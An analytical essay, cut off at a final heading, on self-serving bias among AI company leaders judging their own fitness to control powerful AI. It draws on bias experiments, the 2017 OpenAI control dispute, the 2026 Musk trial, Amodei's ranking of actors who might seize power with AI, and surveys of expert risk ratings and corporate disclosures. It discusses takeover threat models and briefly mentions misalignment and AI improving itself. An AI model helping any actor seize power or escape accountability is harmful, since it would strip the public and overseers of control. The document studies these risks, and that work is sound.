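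Real negotiators also choose what to compare themselves with. Babcock and Loewenstein review a field study in which teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania each named the towns they considered comparable. According to Scientific American's *A Fun DIY Science Goodie*, the unions picked towns that paid teachers well, the boards picked towns that didn't, and little overlap between the lists strongly predicted a strike. The negotiators may have been posturing, as Autor points out in his notes, and they weren't randomly assigned to their jobs. Still, AI has no agreed list of comparable cases either, so a leader who wants to centralise the technology can compare it to nuclear weapons, and one who wants to sell it can compare it to electricity.

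### Arguing for a position changes beliefs

AI leaders have a stake in their organisations and also argue for them to investors, legislators and recruits. Arguing for a position seems to change people's beliefs even when they have almost nothing to gain.

In a classroom exercise described in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention* (Spamann, 2020), 391 law students acted out a Supreme Court hearing of a real insider-trading case. Their roles were randomly assigned, and none of them had a client or a fee. In most of the classes, they predicted the outcome within about 40 minutes of getting a role. More than half of the students who had argued for the government predicted that it would win, compared with fewer than 20% of those who had argued against it. The students playing judges fell in between.

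Debating competitions provide a test on people who argue well and often. Organisers randomly assign teams to speak for or against a motion and give them 15 minutes to prepare. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four competitions, before and after they spoke. The surveys offered prizes for accurate answers to factual questions relevant to the motion. For a motion regretting free movement in the EU, one question was whether more than 35% of British people polled in 2018 thought the Schengen Area had more disadvantages than advantages for their country.

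Before anyone had spoken, the two sides' beliefs about such facts already differed by 7 percentage points, with each side leaning towards the answer that helped it. They also differed by 6 points on how likely the proposers were to win most of the parallel debates in other rooms, where their own skill couldn't affect the result. Debaters' assigned side affected their attitudes less. When they divided money between a neutral charity and one connected with the motion, their side made no clear difference before the debate and only a small one afterwards.

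After an hour of listening to the other side, debaters at the online competitions could name 3.5 arguments for it on average, up from 2.8 before the debate, but the two sides' beliefs stayed about as far apart. The next day, the gap on factual questions was still four-fifths of what it had been straight after the debates. Schwardmann and colleagues attribute part of the gap in beliefs to preparation, because debaters collect more arguments for their own side and then don't allow for that imbalance. They also found that debaters who happened to believe in their assigned side scored higher. An organisation that promotes its most persuasive advocates may therefore promote the people who find it easiest to believe in it.

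The effects at the competitions were about a fifth as large, on average, as those in comparable laboratory studies. Schwardmann and colleagues suggest this may be because journals favour striking results and laboratory researchers pick topics likely to produce them. A comparison with the competitions' judges suggests that the two sides erred equally in opposite directions. If so, and if a neutral person would think a claim 50% likely, each debater would be about 3.5 percentage points off, as if they had seen an extra piece of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.15 to 1. Even so, a distortion of about that size was enough to reverse the choice between one AI project and several in the invented example.

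It is less certain that wishful thinking causes all this. Spamann prefers the term "role-induced bias", because research reviewed in *Role Induced Bias in Court* (Engel and Glockner, 2014) indicates that the bias persists after people give up the role and have no more reason to favour it. On that view, people fit the evidence into a coherent story while they hold the role, and they still believe the story after the motive is gone. So in one of the tests proposed earlier, if an executive sells all their shares and their forecast stays the same, the money may still have shaped the forecast years before.

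### Why warnings and rewards fail

Babcock and colleagues report that telling people about the bias changed neither the bias nor the number of settlements. People who had been told about it expected their opponents to show it but seemed to think they were immune.

People notice bias in others much more readily than in themselves, a tendency that the psychologists Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross called the bias blind spot in a 2002 paper. *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation* (Stark and Milyavsky, 2019) cites that paper as evidence that learning about biases does little to reduce them. The main effect of a seminar on self-serving bias may therefore be to make a chief executive more distrustful of competitors.

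Reminders to be neutral do no better. In two semesters, Spamann showed half the students a message asking for their opinion "as a neutral, sober observer" before they made their prediction. The message had no detectable effect. Engel and Glockner describe a similar result from Simon, Stenstrom and Read, whose participants investigated a cheating case for either a university or a student. Their assigned side biased their judgement even though they had been told to be fair and objective.

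Paying people to be accurate hasn't worked either. At two of the competitions, Schwardmann and colleagues raised the prize for an accurate answer from 5 euros to 50. The gap in factual beliefs did not shrink, and the gap in confidence fell by an amount that could have been due to chance. Stark and Milyavsky report that a prize of 100 euros for predicting a court's ruling also failed to remove the bias of students playing prosecutors and defence lawyers. These failures suggest that the participants sincerely believed in their side, since anyone pretending should have stopped when an honest answer could win them more money.

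A community can know about a bias and still have it. Schwardmann and colleagues asked the judges at two of the competitions, mostly experienced debaters, to predict how far apart the two sides' answers would be. The judges expected a gap of about 10 points on factual questions, when the actual gap was 8, and they predicted the gap in confidence almost exactly. Their accuracy suggests a simple exercise for an AI company. Before anyone looks at the evidence, its leaders could ask well-informed people with no position to defend to predict, in a sealed note, what the company will conclude about its own safety. If the prediction turns out to be correct, the evidence probably had little influence on the conclusion.

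### What power adds

Holding power seems to make people surer of themselves. In five experiments published in 2012, the psychologist Nathanael Fast and co-authors found that people who felt powerful made overconfident decisions and lost money as a result. In three of the experiments, participants were made to feel powerful by recalling a time when they had power over someone else, which is a much milder experience than running a ministry. The overconfidence went away when the experimenters made powerful participants feel incompetent in their role, but few people who work for a president would want to do the same to him or her.

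Schwardmann and colleagues cite some evidence from outside the laboratory, in research by Huffman and co-authors on managers who misremembered feedback about their past performance in ways that kept them overconfident. A leader judging how well the organisation has used its power so far may also remember the past too favourably, so the written record is a better guide.

Overconfidence differs from self-serving bias, since a person can be too sure of an unwelcome conclusion. Fast and his co-authors did not measure how people judge the danger of their own power. But the two errors could combine, because a leader who slightly underrates that danger and is too sure of the estimate has little reason to seek a second opinion.

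### Listing the weaknesses of one's own case

The most successful exercise in the lawsuit experiments takes a few minutes. Babcock and colleagues asked about half of their pairs, after they had read the file, to think carefully about the weaknesses in their own case and write them down. Nobody showed the lists to the other side. Only one of the 23 pairs who did the exercise failed to settle, compared with 9 of the 26 who did not. The average gap between the two predictions of the judge's award was $4,676 with the exercise and $21,783 without it, and the smaller gap could be due to chance. The instructions also told people that litigants often overlook their own weaknesses, but warnings had failed before, so the improvement probably came from the writing.

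These findings are striking, but they come from 49 pairs of business students, and later tests have had mixed results. Stark and Milyavsky had 468 law students at twelve American universities play lawyers in a simulated injury case, and gave half of them the exercise. It reduced the bias in their predictions of what a court would do, but did not remove the bias in their judgements of what would be fair. Students who disliked ambiguity and wanted clear answers were more biased on both questions, though the exercise improved their predictions too.

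The exercise has also failed with practising lawyers working on real cases, where it would be most useful. Stark and Milyavsky report that researchers who tried it with them could not reproduce the improvement, and suspected that people with more invested in the outcome resist the exercise more. According to Scientific American, a similar exercise, writing an essay from the other side's point of view, did not work even in Loewenstein's own research, though listing weaknesses "helped a bit".

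Suppose the directors of an AI company use the exercise on the question "should our organisation control this technology?" They might write that thieves could steal the model, that the safety team is too small, and that the chief executive could use the model to escape the board's control. The first two weaknesses are arguments for a bigger security budget and more staff, so an honest list could leave the company larger and no more constrained. The third is an argument for limiting the company, and the directors are most likely to leave it out, especially if the chief executive is at the table. In a lawsuit, the opponent will raise whatever a litigant omits and a judge will eventually rule, but the directors have no opponent or judge. They could improve the exercise by requiring at least one weakness that more money and authority would not fix.

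The question also mixes two kinds of judgement. One is a forecast of how likely the company is to abuse its position, and the exercise might improve that forecast. The other is whether the company is entitled to the position, which is closer to the question of fairness. Stark and Milyavsky's students stayed biased on fairness after listing their weaknesses.

### Considering the opposite

Listing weaknesses is one version of a broader technique, making people think of reasons they might be wrong. The technique has a good record, according to reviews by Babcock and colleagues and by Stark and Milyavsky. People who listed arguments against their answers to general-knowledge questions became less overconfident about those answers. The technique also led MBA students to make more realistic predictions about how many job offers they would get. In a 1984 study by Lord, Lepper and Preston, telling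 people to consider the opposite removed the bias in how they took in evidence about capital punishment, while telling them to be fair and impartial had no effect. This may be because considering the opposite is a specific task, whereas people can believe they are being fair without doing anything new.

However, most of the successes involved questions in which people had no strong stake. The capital punishment study and the job-offer predictions are more encouraging because those participants cared about the answer.

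A leader can test the belief that their organisation should control a technology by considering the opposite, but the result depends on which opposite they choose. The alternative that comes to mind first is control by the most frightening competitor, and thinking hard about that makes the leader's own control look better, so the exercise can strengthen the belief it was supposed to test. A better opposite is that no single organisation has control, or that the leader's organisation has it under limits it cannot lift. The leader could also imagine that, ten years from now, their control has ended in disaster, and explain how without blaming a rival.

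Another check is for the leader to ask whether they would have accepted the same explanation from a competitor whose model had failed the same safety test. This catches double standards, but it doesn't help when nobody has gathered the evidence, such as when a company has never looked for hidden loyalties in its own models.

Davies and Roy-Stang apply this kind of research to AI in *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts* (2025). They worry that developers will plan only for the dangers that come to mind first, and suggest that companies require teams to document several possible risks before choosing which to work on. Making the exercise compulsory partly addresses the blind spot, because people who think they are unbiased are unlikely to volunteer. But a team could still list only ways that outsiders might misuse a model and leave out misuse by its own management.

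### Reasoning as if one did not know one's position

In 2019, Karen Huang, Joshua Greene and Max Bazerman tested the veil of ignorance in seven experiments with more than 6,000 participants. Some participants first considered a dilemma from behind the veil and then answered it in its ordinary form. They were more likely than the others to choose what did the most good overall, including when they gave real money to charity.

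Huang and co-authors later tried the exercise on a question in which people had a personal stake. During the Covid-19 pandemic, they asked whether a scarce ventilator should go to a younger patient, who would probably gain more years of life. Older participants tended to oppose this, but those who first imagined not knowing their own age came to favour it. A second, larger study found the same result. This is the most direct evidence that imagining a different position can overcome self-interest, although the older participants were answering a survey and gave up nothing by changing their minds.

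On the question of who should control AI, the veil of ignorance greatly reduces the influence of self-interest but leaves beliefs unchanged. A chief executive behind the veil could be any of about eight billion people and would almost certainly be one of the governed, so the personal attractions of ruling, such as status or the chance to shape the future, count for almost nothing. An executive convinced that their company is the most careful will still conclude that an ordinary citizen would want that company in charge. People answering the ventilator question could rely on an agreed fact, that younger patients usually have more years to live. No comparable fact is available about how a company would behave with power that nobody has ever had.

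Imagining that you don't know which side you're on also reduces bias less than actually not knowing. In the 1995 lawsuit experiment, some participants read the case file before they learned which side they were on. An executive who tries the veil of ignorance after ten years at a company has already been interpreting the evidence with a known stake. Babcock and colleagues concede that real litigants have the same problem, because they know from the start whether they were riding the motorcycle or driving the car.

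The veil and the list of weaknesses correct different errors. In the invented choice between one AI project and several, the veil might help people whose only mistake was to discount the harm of their own rule, but no amount of work on their forecasts would. The veil would not help people who weighed all the catastrophes equally but skewed the probabilities. Most leaders probably don't know which error they are making, so they need both exercises.

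### From students to boards and cabinets

A cabinet deciding who will control AI is in a very different position from students bargaining over $10, but experienced professionals also misjudge cases in which they have a stake. Chao and colleagues describe a survey of 481 American litigators, each of whom named a minimum goal for a case that was heading for trial. The median lawyer estimated a 70% chance of reaching that goal, but only 56% of the lawyers reached theirs. In a study of California civil trials that Stark and Milyavsky cite, 61% of plaintiffs and 24% of defendants had turned down settlement offers better than what they got in court. Neither a lawyer's years of experience nor the ranking of their law school made a difference.

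Both studies have selection problems that the experiments don't. Lawyers partly choose their cases, which could explain some of their optimism, and a study of trials leaves out people who sensibly settled. The debating competitions avoid both problems. In those competitions, debaters with more than the median years of experience showed less than half the bias of the others on factual questions, but were just as confident in their side's case. If AI leaders are similar, long experience might help them judge particular facts more accurately without making them any less sure that their own organisation should be in charge.

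Larger stakes could make judgement more or less biased. A director whose decision might kill millions has a reason to be careful that no student has. But the director also has more to lose by admitting that the company is dangerous and, unlike the debaters, won't receive a prize for accuracy. The failure with practising lawyers suggests that self-interest can outweigh the reason to be careful, though it is only one failure, and lawyers have clients who pay them to fight.

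Boards and cabinets also learn most of what they know through other people. Sadka, Seira and Woodruff (2018), in *Information and Bargaining through Agents*, ran an experiment on live cases in Mexico's largest labour court. Giving the parties a personalised prediction of the outcome doubled the settlement rate, but only when the worker was there to receive it. A representative may not pass the information on, or may present it in a way that suits them. If a company's safety staff carefully list the weaknesses in the case for the company having control, and the chief executive summarises the list for the board, the directors may benefit much less from it.

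Unlike AI leaders, litigants also have the advantage of eventually hearing a verdict. Even so, Babcock and colleagues think it would take many bad verdicts to persuade someone that the fault lay in their own judgement and not in unfair judges. An organisation deciding whether to take control of a powerful technology may get to make that decision only once. If it was wrong about its own trustworthiness, the people who could tell it so may no longer have any power over it.

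## How AI company leaders have described their own power and their rivals'

In 2017, OpenAI's founders tried to agree on who would control the company and whatever it built. They argued by email, judging a rival's power and their own in the same messages. Private messages to colleagues are also better evidence of sincere belief than speeches.

### The 2017 fight for control of OpenAI

In May 2015 Sam Altman, then head of the startup incubator Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk to suggest a Manhattan Project for AI. He wrote that humanity would almost certainly develop AI whatever anyone did, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". Google owned DeepMind, the laboratory run by Demis Hassabis. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces the message from court records. Altman, Musk, Greg Brockman, the researcher Ilya Sutskever and others founded OpenAI as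 a nonprofit that December.

By 2017 OpenAI's founders had concluded that they needed billions of dollars for computing power. OpenAI (2024) published much of the correspondence that followed in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*. In July 2017 Musk forwarded an article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 and called it "maybe another reason to change course". Brockman agreed, and thought OpenAI should become a for-profit company in 2018 and later a government project.

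In September Musk proposed terms under which he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", though he expected this to change quickly. He would appoint four directors, and Sutskever, Brockman and Altman would hold three seats. As investors and independent members joined, the board would grow to perhaps 16, leaving him with a quarter of the votes. But a new director would need the approval of all but one of the existing directors, so Musk's four appointees could have blocked every newcomer and kept their majority for as long as he wanted.

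On 20 September Sutskever and Brockman objected that the structure gave Musk "a path where you end up with unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had said he didn't want that, but he had also insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know who was in charge, even though he said he hated the job. Musk had argued that their ability to leave was their greatest power. They replied that the company would matter much more than any individual once it was on track to build AGI.

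They also wrote that they shared Musk's worry that Hassabis could create "an AGI dictatorship", and that it would therefore be a bad idea to create a structure in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose to. They were holding a colleague to the standard they all applied to a competitor. The published emails, parts of which OpenAI redacted, contain no evidence that Hassabis wanted to rule anyone. The fear seems to have been based on DeepMind's lead, and anyone who overtook DeepMind would have deserved the same suspicion.

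Sutskever and Brockman also wrote that they couldn't fully trust Altman's judgement because they didn't understand what he wanted. They said his reasons for wanting to be chief executive had changed, and asked whether AGI was really his main motivation and how it connected to his political goals.

They also criticized themselves, admitting that the prospect of making money in two or three years had driven their decisions: "we thought that our equity is good enough, so why worry?" They said they had been ready to ignore the question of long-term control, while Altman stood his ground. People in their position rarely write down that a financial stake kept them from thinking about the danger of their own project. The money seems to have kept them from asking the question, unlike the participants in the lawsuit experiments, who asked it but gave biased answers. They also said they had kept quiet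 for fear of losing Musk and Altman as partners, a conscious choice that no exercise for reducing bias would have changed.

Musk replied nine minutes later that discussions were over and that he would stop funding OpenAI until the others firmly committed to staying. In January 2018 he wrote that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google" and proposed a major expansion of either OpenAI or AI work at Tesla, his car company. He left the board the next month. By December he said OpenAI had a 0% chance of mattering next to Google without a dramatic change.

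Bias would explain why Musk treated Google's strength as alarming and his own control as a practical detail, but so would self-interest. He was OpenAI's biggest backer and wanted a proportionate stake. According to OpenAI, he said on one call that he needed to accumulate $80 billion for a city on Mars. In his published emails, he never estimates how dangerous his own control would be, so there is no estimate to compare with a disinterested person's.

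In January 2018 Brockman told Musk that OpenAI was "uniquely" on course to solve AI safety, at least in broad strokes, within three years, but it did not. Bias in favour of his own team would explain the forecast, but so would general optimism about the technology or a wish to keep a wealthy donor interested.

OpenAI published these emails in December 2024 to defend itself against a lawsuit by Musk. In its summary, OpenAI says Musk demanded "absolute control". That phrase comes from his co-founders and is stronger than anything in his own email about the board. However, the court's copy of the 20 September exchange matches OpenAI's almost word for word, and OpenAI left in the awkward questions about Altman.

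### What the trial added

Musk's 2024 lawsuit accusing OpenAI, Altman, Brockman and Microsoft of betraying the nonprofit's mission reached a federal court in Oakland in late April 2026. Musk presented himself as the defender of the original safety mission, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported his testimony that at OpenAI's founding, Google had all the money, computers and talent, and "there was no counterbalance".

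Altman testified that he and his co-founders started OpenAI partly because they thought no one person could control AGI, "no matter how good their intents are" (Fortune, 2026). According to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026), Altman said Musk claimed to want control only in the early days but would not sign anything to that effect. When the others asked what would happen to that control if he died, Musk said something like "maybe I should pass it to my children".

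If Altman's account is right, Musk refused the kind of enforceable limit that would have let his partners stop relying on his intentions. Quartz reported Altman as saying that Musk demanded control because he was generally unwilling to trust other people with important decisions and because he had a personal rule of joining only ventures he controlled. The rule would have led to the same demand in any industry, so it is not evidence of how he judged the danger of AI. The distrust is closer to self-serving bias, since it involves believing that one's own decisions are safer than other people's.

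Altman was also a defendant describing a competitor nine years after the event, and both men had wanted to be chief executive. His opposition to one-man control may have been sincere, but it also kept his main rival for the job out of power. Money is a less obvious motive. Altman has repeatedly said he holds no direct stake in OpenAI, although he confirmed in court that he has an indirect one through Y Combinator.

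Musk's lawyers attacked Altman's honesty. Former directors testified that they had removed him in 2023 for a "pattern of behavior related to his honesty, candor and resistance to board oversight". He returned five days later, after employees protested. Asked in court whether he was completely trustworthy, Altman said, "I believe so." The directors' testimony is more relevant to the risk of concentrated power, because it suggests that OpenAI's board could not enforce its decision to remove its chief executive.

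On 18 May, a nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued OpenAI too late. The judge agreed and dismissed the case (Michigan Public, *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). The jurors did not decide whether Altman and Brockman had broken a charitable trust. They also did not reach OpenAI's argument that Musk had "unclean hands" because he had tried to hire away its staff for a rival business (Law360, *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*). Musk's lawyer announced an appeal, but Fortune reported that the judge suggested it would be difficult because the timing was a question of fact.

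### Amodei's ranking

In his January 2026 essay on the risks of AI, *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei listed the actors he feared might use AI to seize power, in order of severity. He looked for those with the most access to AI, the most political power to begin with, or a history of repression.

| Amodei's order | Why he worries | Why he does not worry more |
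|---|---|---|
| The Chinese Communist Party | Second only to the US in AI, autocratic, already runs a high-tech surveillance state | Years behind in making advanced chips in quantity |
| Democracies with strong AI | AI tools need so few operators that leaders could get around the usual safeguards | They have those safeguards, and the world needs them to resist autocracies |
| Other autocracies with large datacenters | Could seize the datacenters and run powerful AI on them | They don't develop leading models themselves |
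| AI companies | Control datacenters, the best models, the expertise and contact with huge numbers of users | Lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure, and much of what they would need to do is illegal or would look very suspicious |

Amodei puts his own industry last, as one would expect if he had a self-serving bias, though he could easily have left it out. He calls the subject "somewhat awkward" for a chief executive, warns that companies could use their products to brainwash their users, and says that ordinary corporate governance is unlikely to be adequate. He suggests that companies publicly promise not to stockpile military hardware privately or let any one person use large amounts of computing power without accountability.

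He also writes that people should worry about AI being used to seize power "likely substantially more" than about individuals and small groups using it for destruction. The opposite ranking would be more convenient for a company hoping to justify keeping its best models to itself, because restricting access is a remedy for misuse by small groups. But he expects the threat to come from "larger and more established actors", which mostly means governments, so he could be very worried about seizures of power and still underrate the chance that he or his company would attempt one.

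He ranks China first among the dangers and AI companies last, and his remedies follow the same order. To counter China, he wants to ban sales of chips and chip-making tools to it and to arm democracies with AI, which Anthropic supplies to American defence and intelligence agencies. For AI companies, he recommends scrutiny and suggests voluntary promises. The measures against China would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors and bring Anthropic customers, while those for AI companies would place some burden on it.

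The reasons for putting companies last are also weaker than they look. A company lacks the infrastructure of a state, but Amodei fears democratic governments partly because AI can replace the people who make up that infrastructure. If a president could do without thousands of obedient officials, a chief executive might too. Amodei also warns that each generation of AI will help build the next, so the leader may become impossible to catch, and concludes that an authoritarian country must not gain that lead first. He says this loop has already started at Anthropic, so the warning applies to his own company as well.

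The ranking may still be right. A historian with no connection to AI might well put the Chinese Communist Party first, because it has an army, a police force and a record of repression, which no AI company has. Amodei also has information that outsiders lack. A cynic could say that admitting to a small danger is an easy way to earn trust. The ranking is consistent with all of these explanations because it treats AI companies as one group. Separate estimates for Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI would be more revealing, especially if compared with estimates from people with no stake in any of them.

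Anthropic's founding argument comes closer to such a comparison. According to Lawfare, Amodei left OpenAI because he feared it did not take the downsides of AI seriously enough. Lawfare also quotes Anthropic's explanation of its "calculated bet": if powerful AI is coming regardless, safety-focused developers should be at the frontier instead of ceding it to less careful ones. Altman made nearly the same argument about Google in his 2015 email. The resemblance could be a selection effect, since people who think they are no more careful than the leading laboratory have little reason to start another. Either group may have been right about its rival, but both added a competitor to the race because they believed someone else was too careless.

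### Do the warnings serve the companies that give them?

In June 2026 Amodei followed his earlier warnings with proposals for legislation. *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that qualified outsiders test every model above a certain amount of computing power, and that the government be able to block any model it finds too dangerous, with protections against political favouritism. Amodei compares this to US aircraft regulation. He also writes that AI may soon be too powerful to entrust fully to either governments or companies, and cites the East India Company as a business that behaved like a state. But the four dangers the tests would cover do not include a company using AI to gain power.

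In November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlining a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators working inside companies, speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026).

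People who want AI regulated have made similar complaints. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, calls Trump a fool for saying that no regulation is needed, but does not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Dave Karpf, who has spent years analyzing technology executives' manifestos, criticized Amodei in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), after an earlier essay in September called for a slowdown. Karpf agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Amodei's own company is winning the race he wants to slow.

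Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the summary of its legislative framework, places duties on all frontier developers, including Anthropic itself. According to The Decoder, developers would have to report on risk at least every six months and hire an independent evaluator with no financial ties to them. To keep companies from shopping for the most lenient evaluator, Anthropic suggests a system for rating and assigning evaluators. False statements would bring civil penalties, and federal law would override state law only if it were at least as strict.

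A rule that applies to every company can still favour the leader. Suppose, for illustration, that compliance costs $50 million a year. A company with revenue in the tens of billions could easily absorb that, while a challenger with revenue of $100 million would spend half its revenue on compliance. The computing threshold would exempt small developers, so the burden would fall hardest on companies just large enough to threaten the leaders. A limit on speed would restrain the fastest company most, but it could also preserve that company's lead.

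Some details of Anthropic's proposals are hard to explain as an attempt at regulatory capture. A company that wanted to control its regulator would prefer to choose its own evaluator and would want a weak federal law that overrode stronger state ones. Anthropic proposes the opposite on both points. Sacks's charge needs the same scrutiny as Amodei's proposals, because Sacks works for an administration that would have to give up its preferred policy if Amodei were right.

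Karpf (2026) raises a better objection in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, which is that Amodei has given up little for his beliefs. Karpf notes that Amodei was not concerned enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. The company went public that November. Amodei answers the general point by saying that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. His example in *The Adolescence of Technology* is filters that block help with biological weapons, which account for close to 5% of the cost of running some models. The filters are a real expense, but they protect the public from Anthropic's users, not from Anthropic. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission, is a better example here because it is supposed to constrain the company's own leaders.

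Amodei had mixed feelings about a California safety bill in 2024, supported transparency laws in 2025 and asked for binding rules in 2026, when Anthropic had a commercial lead. He attributes the last change to new evidence, above all the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview. Because the evidence and the lead arrived together, the timing doesn't show which changed his mind. Altman and Musk both responded favourably to the September proposal, but a slowdown can help rivals catch up as well as help the leader stay ahead. Self-interest could therefore explain support from either side equally well, which makes it a weak explanation. It would be more informative to see whether Amodei still wanted the same rules after Anthropic had fallen behind.

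Amodei's November essay does fit one prediction of the bias hypothesis. He thinks the risks of building powerful AI can be made "very small" and rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, but he also says authoritarian states must not build it first. His reason is that the danger depends heavily on the choices of the people who build the technology. That is a sensible view, and many people with no financial stake in Anthropic hold it. But it makes his whole case depend on how much more careful one builder is than another, and he is one of the builders. He also argues that Anthropic can improve the rest of the industry more effectively if it is ahead, though he admits that being ahead also speeds everyone up.

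### The case for giving more people access

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and at OpenAI, a competing company, reaches a different conclusion about who should have powerful AI. In a July 2026 post on the blog Windows on Theory, *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, he describes access to strong models as a trade-off between control and distribution, and he is particularly concerned about restricting advanced AI to "the blessed few". He stresses that the opinions are his own.

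Barak accepts narrow restrictions aimed at specific, measurable risks. For more dangerous models, he would combine strong technical safeguards with monitoring. He argues that a North Korean intelligence officer might try an American model if the worst outcome were a refusal, but would reconsider if using it could expose the whole plan. He also rejects the idea that models too risky for the public can safely be kept for internal use or national security, because those uses are the most sensitive and failures can go unnoticed without outside scrutiny.

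Barak's views suit OpenAI. He praises the company for releasing models widely and is happy that nearly a billion people use ChatGPT. He thinks AI will help defenders more than attackers in cybersecurity, and that the most frightening kinds of misalignment are less likely than some researchers believe, although he says the problem remains unsolved. Both judgements make wide release look safer. Working at OpenAI could have biased him, or he could have joined because he already held these views, and his earlier writing would help to show which. He may also be right, and working with the models gives him evidence that most critics lack.

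Parts of the essay are less convenient for his employer. He warns that a pause might entrench the leading laboratories, including OpenAI, much as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty entrenched the countries that already had nuclear weapons. He suggests that people who made their fortunes in AI could become a permanent ruling class. He also wants more transparency about how laboratories use AI internally, and strong AI for the press, ordinary citizens and the bodies that oversee government.

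His argument is weakest on the difference between using a model and controlling it. A billion people with access to ChatGPT have a useful tool, but OpenAI still decides what it will say, when to change it and who gets the next version. Amodei's warning that a company could manipulate its users applies most strongly to the company with the most users. Barak answers that competition between providers would let people leave a model they no longer trusted. That protects them only if they can tell that something is wrong and a good alternative still exists. Wide access limits a government that wants to keep the technology to itself much more than it limits the company that provides it.

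## Which risks companies disclose, test for and write into safety rules

Judging how the industry as a whole treats the danger of its own power takes broader evidence than the emails and essays of a few chief executives. Two studies led by Alexander Saeri of MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, provide some. In the first, experts judged how serious 24 AI risks are. In the second, researchers counted how many of the world's largest companies acknowledge each of those risks in public. If self-serving bias shapes what companies publish, they should say much less about their own power than outsiders think the subject deserves.

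### How seriously experts take concentrated power

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri's team surveyed 272 people from 37 countries in three rounds from September to November 2025, and 214 of them finished every round. The team used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Participants rated only the risks they knew about, with 80 claiming expertise in concentrated power, 84 in weapons and cyberattacks, and 125 in misalignment.

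For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm by how likely they thought each was by 2030. The top level, catastrophe, meant something like a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or "Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in". On average, they put the chance of catastrophe at 18% for concentrated power, 21% for weapons and cyberattacks and about 17% for misalignment if companies and governments carried on as before.

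When the experts imagined companies and governments taking pragmatic, cost-effective precautions, their estimates of the chance of catastrophe fell to 11% for concentrated power, 12% for weapons and cyberattacks, and 9% for misalignment. One expert called concentrated power perhaps the most persistent risk, because the organisations developing AI are often the best placed to capture its benefits. But the estimates are too uncertain to rank the three risks firmly. For instance, the 95% confidence interval around the 18% estimate runs from 12% to 25%.

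The survey's 18% is for a broad category that also covers an unfair distribution of AI's benefits, so it is not the chance of an AI-enabled coup. One expert supported a rating by pointing out that ten companies, most of them in AI, make up 38% of the S&P 500. Another expected large companies to squeeze out promising start-ups. Neither would amount to extreme power concentration as Stead and Hobbs define it. An executive could therefore accept the 18% and still think that a takeover by their own company was very unlikely.

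The percentages are probably too high. Saeri's team warns that people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be unusually worried, and that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than the best forecasters do. Estimates from forecasting tournaments put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%, although they covered only events that would kill at least 800 million people.

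For judging bias, how experts rank concentrated power against other risks matters more than how high they rate it. Specialists may exaggerate the risk they study, but all 272 experts were also asked to pick the three risks that worried them most. Concentrated power came second, chosen by 23.5%, behind weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%.

Few of these experts had an obvious stake in the answer. Of the 227 who named their type of employer, 102 worked at universities, 12 in government and only nine at frontier AI companies. The panel is therefore a reasonable stand-in for people with nothing to gain from concentrated power, though academics who expect to be left out could be biased towards overestimating the risk. A direct test would compare company employees' estimates with everyone else's, but nine people are too few for that.

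### What the largest companies acknowledge

In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) looked for the same 24 risks in the public documents of 200 listed companies, made up of the 100 largest in the world by market value and 100 drawn at random from the next 900. They collected 539 documents, including an annual report from every company and any AI policies, sustainability reports and similar statements they could find. A language model picked out passages that recognised a risk, and human reviewers made the final decision on whether each company recognised each risk. A company got credit for recognising a risk even if it described no response to it.

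Thirty-two of the 100 largest companies acknowledged no AI risk. Thirteen of the 100 develop general-purpose models, including Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Alibaba. The table shows the companies' statements beside the experts' estimates of severe or catastrophic harm, defined as at least roughly 100 deaths or $100 million in losses.

| Risk | Experts' chance of severe or catastrophic harm by 2030 | Largest 100 companies acknowledging it | The 13 general-purpose developers acknowledging it |
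|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 50% | 35 | 8 |
| Concentrated power | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Developers racing one another | 53% | 0 | 0 |
| Discrimination | 39% | 41 | 11 |
| Misalignment | 39% | 2 | 2 |

Across all the risks, Saeri and colleagues found no correlation between how severe the experts thought a risk was and how many companies acknowledged it. The experts rated concentrated power and weapons almost equally dangerous, yet 35 companies mentioned weapons or cyberattacks and none mentioned concentrated power. Misalignment and discrimination also got nearly identical ratings, but 2 companies mentioned misalignment and 41 mentioned discrimination. Among the developers alone, 62% mentioned weapons or cyberattacks, 15% mentioned misalignment and none mentioned concentrated power.

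### Bias, or only what costs money?

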